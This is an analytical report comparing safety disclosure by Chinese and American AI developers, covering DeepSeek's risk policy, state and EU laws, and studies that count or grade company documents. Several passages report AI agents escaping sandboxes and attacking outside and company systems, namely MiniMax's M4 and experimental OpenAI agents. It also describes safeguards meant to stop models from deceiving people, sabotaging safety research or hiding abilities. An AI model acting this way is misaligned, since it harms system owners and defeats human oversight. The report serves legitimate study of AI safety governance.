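DeepSeek disclosed little about safety at first. The AI Agent Index's page on DeepSeek-V3, which the company announced in December 2024, lists its safety policies as "Unknown".

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. In the technical report, the company explained that the last stage of training rewarded R1 for being helpful and harmless. DeepSeek also reported that R1 did worse than V3 on a set of factual questions in Chinese because safety training had made it refuse some of them, and estimated that it would otherwise have scored above 70%. The company did not report how much safer the training had made the model.

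This was the case even though people in China were talking about AI risk. In a commentary from the same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, observed that concern about risk was growing alongside the capabilities of Chinese models. Several Chinese developers had signed an industry safety pledge weeks earlier.

DeepSeek published more in September 2025, beginning with a general guide to how its models work. It said it was explaining them because users have a right to know and because improper use carries risks. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company warned that its models could invent facts and that people could abuse them, and notes that the government was tightening its oversight of the industry at the time. The guide covered DeepSeek's models in general, so it could not replace test results for a particular model.

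Later that month, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek had added a safety evaluation and other details in response to reviewers' comments. The company tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own questions, in many languages and with jailbreaks. It concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer with the "risk control system" that checks conversations on DeepSeek's hosted service. People who downloaded R1 got it without that system, so it was less safe unless they added their own checks.

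The evaluation in Nature was a clear improvement on the January report, but it mainly measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers. DeepSeek recognised that better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more practical. Unlike OpenAI, which sets a threshold for biology, it did not define how much help would be too much. R1 had already been available for eight months when the evaluation was published.

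The V4 report and model card, published in April 2026, include no comparable evaluation. DeepSeek had by then shown it could produce one, so the omission is more revealing than it was in January 2025. Most likely, Nature's reviewers had asked for the earlier evaluation and nobody had the same influence over V4's documents. DeepSeek may also have tested V4 for severe risks and kept the results private, as it reportedly did with its evaluation in 2025.

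DeepSeek released an updated V4-Pro on 13 August. NVIDIA offers the model to developers, and its page for the update still refers readers to the original V4 report (NVIDIA, 2026). DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to assess the updated model independently, and Concordia published its assessment on 25 November. DeepSeek's new policy came out eight days later.

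### The policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek calls the 12-page document a summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes using AI to persuade or deceive people on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The list is close to the one in the European Union's code of practice, which also includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

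程 explains that in each area DeepSeek first tests what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 illustrates the difference between the first two steps with deception, since a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. OpenAI also tests ability and behaviour separately.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups of existing models, the best ones with open weights and the most capable ones overall. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

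| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | DeepSeek analyses how close the model is to its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and gets approval from its ethics committee |
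| L3 | At or above the frontier models | The analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines, DeepSeek records that margin internally, and the committee approves |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. If the remaining risk is too high, the company will not go ahead with the release. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

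DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its open weights separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes two approvals, so permission to offer a model online would not automatically allow DeepSeek to release the weights. Before an open release, the company must test the model in all four areas without the hosted service's filters. This testing directly addresses the objection that downloaded models come without those filters. It addresses the risk of users retraining a model less fully, although DeepSeek promises to prefer safeguards that still work after release for L2 models.

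The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that is excellent at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would then count as L1 for cyberattacks, even if it would have been L2 or L3 a month earlier. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that releasing the weaker model adds little danger because attackers already have a better one. But if every developer followed this rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify, and the total risk could keep growing. DeepSeek partly allows for this by recording both the risk that a model adds and its contribution to the cumulative risk. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking instead describes what a model can do regardless of what competitors offer.

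The tiers V4 would have fallen into can't be worked out from its technical report, which has no test of hacking or biology. According to TechNode, DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area and does not use an overall ranking. In the report, DeepSeek called V4-Pro the best open model on core tasks and estimated that its reasoning was about three to six months behind the frontier, which might suggest L2 if the tiers were based on an overall ranking.

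The conditions for L3 leave DeepSeek a lot of discretion. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. 程 also asks how DeepSeek will measure that margin. Outsiders will find the rule hardest to check for the most capable models, where a mistake could do the most harm.

The ethics committee that enforces the policy has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will therefore judge their own teams' product. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires the staff who evaluate a model to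 be organisationally independent of the staff who release it. This is a useful protection, but DeepSeek still makes the final decision itself, as OpenAI does.

One promised safeguard conflicts with DeepSeek's current practice. According to 程, DeepSeek intends its licence and terms of use to cover the harms in all four areas. The V4 card lists the MIT License as the only acceptable use policy for the downloaded weights, and that licence does not forbid any particular use. To keep its promise, DeepSeek would have to add separate terms or change the licence. Even then, it would have little chance of enforcing the terms against an anonymous user.

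DeepSeek's easiest promise to check is that it will publish a model card with every new general-purpose model, and a technical report where it considers one appropriate. In each card, DeepSeek must confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas it covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for the release. The April card already included most of the other required information, such as the architecture, licence and data, so these additions would be the biggest change. The summary could still be very brief, and DeepSeek has not promised the kind of detail that OpenAI gives on its virology test.

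### What MiniMax disclosed about M4

MiniMax launched M4 in early December 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, that the model has 2.7 trillion parameters and that MiniMax had found serious hacking abilities while training and testing it.

M4 broke modern encryption schemes that experts had reviewed and that had no publicly known breaks. It also found and repaired many severe flaws in widely used kinds of open-source software without relying on published reports of them. In other cases, it combined several weaknesses to escape its sandbox, gain higher privileges on outside computers and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its internal security as a result.

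US companies usually put dangerous capability findings like these in a system card. MiniMax's disclosure of the attack on its own systems is especially informative because the company had a reason to withhold it. The disclosure also gives outsiders a rare example of a Chinese developer changing its internal security because of a test result.

The account lacks most of the details a reader needs to judge how capable M4 is. Ma does not report how many attempts the model made, how often it succeeded or how much people helped. It is also unclear whether M4 attacked the company's systems because testers told it to or because it was looking for a shortcut in training. If it was looking for a shortcut, the finding would be about the model's behaviour as well as its ability.

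MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a limited number of qualifying research institutions in China. This resembles Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos. Such a restriction is easier to maintain on a hosted service. If MiniMax releases M4's weights, the restriction's effectiveness will depend on whether the company removed the abilities or only trained the model not to use them, because users could reverse that training.

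### Changes in practice and in disclosure

Chinese companies now disclose more about safety. Before September 2025, DeepSeek had published almost nothing about its models' safety. By December 2026, readers could find a safety evaluation in Nature, an assessment by an outside organisation and a policy with conditions for future releases. MiniMax had publicly described model abilities that could do serious damage. Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly disclosed new restrictions against misuse.

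It is harder to show how much practice has changed, because some of the work may have begun before the companies wrote about it, and some published rules may not yet be in use. If the press report about DeepSeek's private evaluation is right, the company was already testing for frontier risks in 2025. It is also unclear when DeepSeek formed its ethics committee. Yicai Global calls the committee newly established, while 程 reports only that DeepSeek has now revealed its existence for the first time.

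The outside assessment of V4-Pro is better evidence of a change in practice, since DeepSeek commissioned it and Concordia can confirm that it took place. MiniMax's decision to hold back some of M4's abilities is also more than a change in what the company publishes, because the decision limited what the public received. Researchers can check whether the public version lacks those abilities.

Outside pressure may explain some of the change, since Nature's reviewers, regulators and foreign customers all have reasons to ask for safety information. Ma's article presents the new restrictions as proof that Chinese companies are responsible, but it appeared in a state-run newspaper, which has an interest in giving that impression. Liu Wei, a Beijing researcher Ma interviewed, thinks the conditions for releasing the most advanced systems are getting stricter, but sees no retreat from open source.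 DeepSeek's policy, as written, fits that description.

Liu doubts that companies will always follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek is likely to face this conflict when it has a model that beats every open competitor in one of the four risk areas. Releasing the weights would bring the company attention and users, but under the policy it would first have to test the model without filters and get the committee's approval. It would then have to give the results and the reasons for the decision in the model card.

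## Disclosure rules in the two countries and what silence means

The lack of a section on hacking or biological weapons can mean different things in an American and a Chinese release paper, because the two countries have different disclosure rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish some safety results with each new frontier model. China requires companies to test chatbots and other public AI services before launch, but the results go to the government.

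### What American states require at release

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any developer of such a model must publish a "transparency report" no later than the day it releases the model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use.

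Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A system card or model card that contains this information counts as the report. Offering a model for download counts as a release, so the duty also applies to open-weight developers.

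A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition doesn't cover biased answers or bad health advice, so a company can still leave them out of its paper.

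SB 53 lets companies choose which tests to run. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise the assessments it carries out under that framework. The law sets no minimum level of detail, so a company could comply without reporting how many attempts a model had or how testers elicited its capabilities.

Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see where information was removed. But a company that writes a very short summary can leave information out with little need for redaction.

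Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Lawmakers lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. They also exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the approach behind the law, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. So far the law does more to secure disclosure than verification, since it doesn't require independent checks of release papers.

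New York and Illinois have followed California closely. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires almost the same contents in the release report as California's law does. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including on what companies must publish. The office could therefore require the details that California leaves to the companies.

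Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and give it the unredacted versions of its published documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

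The auditor will check whether the company complied with the law and followed its own framework. That is a narrower question than whether its models are safe, but an audit could still catch a company that described a test in its release paper and never ran it. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience.

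### The European code

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published the month before, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

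That chapter covers the most capable models. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, the test results and the reasons for releasing it, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. American companies that signed the code therefore write one account of a model for the public and another for the regulator, which can be more detailed.

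| Rule | Duty of a large developer at release | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish nearly the same summaries | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish nearly the same summaries in machine-readable form | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
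| EU AI Act, with the code | Report to the AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company rated High for hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with this release.

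According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards for a model at this level, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to disregard its framework, so a violation could now lead to a fine.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model at the High level could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The company believed that the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

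Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project added that the claim of low autonomy was hard to accept because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led worldwide rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's defence depends on whether the system card explained the old rule or changed it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but the company must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. If companies can decide what a rule means in the same paper that announces the model, the rule will restrain them very little. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

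The dispute also shows a benefit of the law. The Midas Project could compare a published framework with a published system card and make a specific accusation. Before 2026, it could have made the same comparison, but the framework was then a voluntary policy, so OpenAI would have faced only embarrassment on the matters this law covers.

### Safety work before release

SB 53's release rules do not apply while a company is still testing a model internally. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

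The law's wording helps explain the gap. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and according to the Assembly analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the omission a mistake.

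California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The court has not yet tested those allegations, but general laws like these can also apply to what a company tells the public about safety.

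Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks of internal deployment, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Latham & Watkins notes that a June 2026 executive order also set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. An American company that publishes nothing about a particular test may therefore have reported it to a government too.

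### What Chinese companies file

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They took effect that August. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion, such as a general-purpose chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

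The company applies through the Cyberspace Administration's provincial office, which reviews the application before the national administration does. The filing includes a report on the company's own safety assessment, the service agreement, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. A company that launches without completing the process risks an order to suspend the service, which could cost it far more than a fine in California.

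A technical standard sets the tests. The standards committee published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex or age;
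- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation;
- inaccurate and unreliable answers, which matter most in services such as medical advice.

Under the 2024 version, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit guards against excessive refusals, as do OpenAI's tests with harmless requests.

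These tests mainly examine what a model says. None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to design a pathogen, break into a computer system without help or escape human control. A question about making a weapon could appear in the test under illegal content, but the model would pass by refusing, as in Moonshot's tests of K2. A 90% pass mark also suits a different kind of risk from those in SB 53, because a single accurate answer about making a biological weapon could matter more than 900 harmless answers.

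The 2024 standard advises companies to pay attention to severe risks, including AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But it provides no test, threshold or reporting form for these risks.

Company staff and government reviewers see the assessment results, while the public sees only lists of services that have completed the process, with details such as the company's name and the filing date but no scores. China's 2023 measures require officials to protect trade secrets they learn during an assessment. They do not forbid companies from publishing their own results, so a Chinese company that leaves its scores out of its technical report has usually chosen to do so.

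On a plain reading, the filing rule does not appear to cover laboratories that only release model weights for others to download. The measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. Another company that built a public chatbot on the model would have to file. DeepSeek and Moonshot run their own chatbots, so they have to file, but the assessment covers the service, including its filters, and may show little about the version that people download.

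An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in China on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI calls for better risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision but does not require companies to publish test results. In July, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark because it considered the existing frameworks inadequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's subjects as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

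The new benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard. If the lists are the same, it will test the same risks more thoroughly, with automated attacks and human oversight, but it still will not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### The promises companies made

Voluntary pledges cover some of the severe risks that the Chinese filing leaves out. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to be open about how they applied them. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but were to share more with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

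The signatories included Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai had not published a framework. Google also signed, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. No law required these documents at the time, but their absence is evidence that the two companies broke a promise or were late in keeping it.

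In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the commitments did not require them to publish thresholds for severe risks by a fixed date. It is therefore much harder to show that a company broke its word by leaving a section out of a technical report.

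### How much silence reveals

A calculation shows how much publishing habits matter. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for either country. Suppose 100 of 200 companies test their models for severe risks. Only those 100 have results to publish.

Suppose 100 companies tested their models and 100 did not. If 90% of the testers publish, 10 of the 110 silent companies have tested, or about 9%. If only 10% of the testers publish, 90 of the 190 silent companies have tested, or about 47%. In that case, silence provides almost no evidence about whether a company tested, because the chance was 50% before anyone looked at a paper.

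In general, if a share *t* of companies test and a share *p* of those publish, the chance that a silent company has tested is *t*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *tp*). The answer depends on both numbers:

| Companies that test | Testers that publish | Chance that a silent company tested |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 47% |
| 95% | 10% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |

California's SB 53 should raise the publishing rate among large developers. If one of them releases a new frontier model without publishing results on catastrophic risk, it most likely either did no such assessment under its framework or broke the law. A reader should first check that the model is large enough for SB 53 to apply. Silence is still weak evidence about tests the law does not cover, such as those for political bias.

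For Chinese companies, what silence means depends on the kind of test. A company with a public chatbot has almost certainly tested it for the content risks in the standard, because it had to before launch. This case is closest to the table's third row. Few Chinese companies publish results on severe risks, and outsiders don't know how many test for them. The true figure could be near the second row or the fourth, and readers cannot tell which from the release papers alone.

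A common defence of Chinese companies is that they do the safety work but report it to the state. This is right about content safety. A Chinese technical report with no safety section can come from a company that has answered thousands of test questions and submitted a long assessment. The Future of Life Institute also gives regulation much of the credit for the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, though it says the ratings do not reflect much safety leadership by the companies themselves.

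The defence is much weaker on severe risks, because the standard filing has no place for the results of a virology test or a hacking trial. A company could still run such tests privately or share the results with officials through another channel, as DeepSeek may have done in 2025, but the filing is not evidence of either. It is fairest to assume that a silent Chinese developer with a public chatbot has tested for harmful content, and to treat its work on severe risks as unknown.

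A company's silence is more informative if it has promised to publish, as DeepSeek did in its December policy. If DeepSeek's next model card has no summary of severe-risk evaluations, readers will have more reason to suspect that something is missing than they had with V4.

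## Studies that code, count and grade company documents

A missing section in one paper is hard to interpret, so some researchers read documents from many companies. They may code the documents (label passages by subject), count how many releases came with safety results, or ask experts to grade what each company has published. Such studies can establish what is normal in each country, but they depend heavily on what companies choose to write about themselves.

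### Coding 44 documents from two countries

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which the United States and China could hold useful talks. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and finished the analysis that June. More than half came from governments or the Chinese Communist Party. Companies produced 13 of the Chinese documents, including release papers and white papers, and three of the American ones, which were the model cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

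The researchers labeled individual passages using an adapted version of AGORA, a scheme that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology designed for classifying whole documents. Readers fluent in English and Chinese went through each document line by line in its original language and marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, ending up with 430. A passage about testing whether a model can help with chemical weapons, for example, could receive one label for the risk and another for the method.

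The team then compared the two countries on each subject. It rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. Two researchers rated each subject independently and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

The US and Chinese documents overlapped strongly on unreliable AI systems and on the need to tell users how a system works. They overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and outside audits, and weakly on information disclosure, the practice that makes release papers possible.

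The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities covers large differences in what companies did. The American developers clearly stated the need for dangerous capability evaluations in their technical reports, model cards and safety policies. Chinese developers knew about this work, and Tencent referred to the American evaluations in a white paper. But Baichuan, another Chinese developer, reported no tests for dangerous capabilities, though it did report tests of its models' general abilities and alignment.

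The closest Chinese equivalent to the American government documents was a safety benchmark from CAICT, a state-linked research institute. Its more than 20 items included hazardous chemicals, which CAICT classed as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model would score well by refusing to produce the forbidden text. The American documents instead dealt with how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 a year later still followed the Chinese pattern, so the difference that the coding showed had lasted.

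The study is weaker evidence about American companies than its size suggests, because so few of the passages came from them:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate documents | 13 | 3 |
| Passages from corporate documents | 115 | 22 |
| All passages | 241 | 189 |
| Corporate share of passages | 48% | 12% |

Federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. Many came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor has since rescinded. So when the researchers compare "U.S." and Chinese positions, they are often comparing the Biden administration with a mixture of Chinese officials and companies.

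The study also cannot establish how common safety reporting was in either country, because the researchers picked release papers that gave detailed insight into safety and governance. That choice makes sense for a study of what companies think. But if nine out of ten Chinese technical reports had nothing on safety, the researchers would have passed over those nine, and their results would not show the gap.

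It is also hard to judge how consistently the team applied its labels, since it did not use a formal measure of agreement between coders. Such a measure matters most for rare labels. Suppose two people each put a label on 10% of passages at random. Both would leave it off 81% of the time and both would apply it 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of passages by pure luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

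kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agreed on 90% of passages and 82% agreement was expected by chance, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues relied instead on team discussion of doubtful cases and an editor's checks of samples from across the collection. They acknowledge that this kind of coding involves interpretation. Their checks would catch many mistakes, but readers can't tell how often another team would have labelled the same passage differently or called a moderate overlap weak.

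Some of the findings are now out of date. In 2024 the researchers found limited recognition in China that AI's power to persuade people could be dangerous, and only some concern about models copying themselves or evading human control. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it is worth checking before citing the study for Chinese companies' current views on these risks.

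### Counting 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, covered far more models but looked for much less in each. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, 31 releases had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. Nine had one at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

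According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), SemiAnalysis counted only specific results that a company had published for a particular version of a model, on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement about the company's commitment to safety would not qualify, and neither would the guide to its models that DeepSeek published in September 2025. The rule also excludes real safety work that a company describes without giving a result.

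Besides the 31 matched releases and the 813 with nothing, another 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result that met the rule. Of the 31, nine had results by launch and 16 got them later, which leaves six whose timing is unclear. The 16 late results appeared a median of 42 days after launch, and the longest delay was 349 days.

Even the nine launch documents contained little about severe risks. Four covered how the model behaved, and only three, from a total of 857 releases, included tests of the model's abilities in cyberattacks or biology. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

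That fraction depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has made. Developers often publish a model in several sizes and then add versions for chat, programming or images. If a company released one model in eight sizes and published safety results only for the largest, it would score 100% in a count of flagships but 12.5% in a count of releases, even though few readers would expect separate biology tests for every size.

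Counting only flagships would give a higher share. The table shows the highest that share could be for hypothetical flagship totals, assuming every safety result SemiAnalysis found belonged to a flagship.

| Releases counted | Highest possible share with any matched result | Highest possible share with a result by launch |
|---|---|---|
| All 857 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 200 flagships | 15.5% | 4.5% |
| 100 flagships | 31% | 9% |
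| 50 flagships | 62% | 18% |

On this assumption, half the flagships could eventually have received a published safety result if there were 62 of them, or about seven per company, which is believable. But half could have had a result by launch only if the nine companies had made just 18 flagships since 2021, or two each. DeepSeek alone has released V3, R1 and V4 since December 2024. So the 3.6% may greatly understate how often Chinese companies report on their most important models, but the conclusion that they seldom do so at launch holds for almost any reasonable denominator.

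Leaving out older models probably wouldn't change the result much either. Reasoning models are a rough stand-in for newer models, since companies began releasing them in late 2024, and they are generally more capable. Antipov reports that 93% of the reasoning models in the sample had no published safety results, compared with 94.9% of all releases.

The sample contains no American developers, so there is no US figure to compare with the 3.6% for China. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every small, specialised and experimental model from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other American developers. The American share would fall well short of 100%, because GPT-4.1 had no safety report at launch and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would count as late. The American share would probably still be much higher than the Chinese one, given how many safety papers OpenAI alone published in autumn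 2026, but it is unknown, so the 3.6% should not be presented as a comparison between the two countries.

Some coverage has also claimed more than the count shows. The headline of Antipov's article says China has thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, but in the article he explains that developers who published no results may still have tested internally. China Economic Review makes the same point. The count also could not include government filings, each of which contains a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.

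SemiAnalysis concludes that Chinese safety policy does more to control services already in use than to slow the development and release of frontier models. Part of its evidence is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2026. In it, the committee discusses models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of sandboxes, but sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. The lack of thresholds supports the firm's conclusion better than the count does, because a country with strict but confidential testing could also have low publication rates.

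Two later results could change the count slightly. Concordia assessed the updated V4-Pro and published its results 104 days after DeepSeek released the model, which would add one late result if SemiAnalysis accepts results from outside evaluators. MiniMax's findings about M4 might add another. Together they would raise the share of all releases with results by about a quarter of a percentage point. If DeepSeek keeps its promise to publish a model card with evaluation results for every new general-purpose model, the share of results available at launch should change much more, at least for that company.

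### Grading nine companies

Unlike SemiAnalysis, which counted models, the Future of Life Institute examines companies. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine developers: five American, three Chinese and Mistral from France. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators across six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Most of the material was public, including system cards, research papers, benchmark scores and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey.

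Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and decided how to weight each indicator. Their grades were averaged within each domain, and then the domain grades were averaged. The experts were told to grade against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, so every company could fail.

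Four of the six domains matter most for judging release papers:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
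| xAI | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The American companies averaged 1.78 overall on a scale where an A is worth 4, while the Chinese companies averaged 0.74. Nationality only partly predicts the grades. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored above the American company xAI, and the three companies with failing grades came from three different continents. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, was also much larger than the gap between the two national averages.

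All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, the domain closest to the subject of a system card. The domain's six indicators cover dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, independent review of safety tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report safety flaws. The institute says it graded assessments that companies had carried out, not ones they had promised. But the elicitation indicator measures how openly a company describes its methods, so a developer that did excellent elicitation and kept it private would score badly on it.

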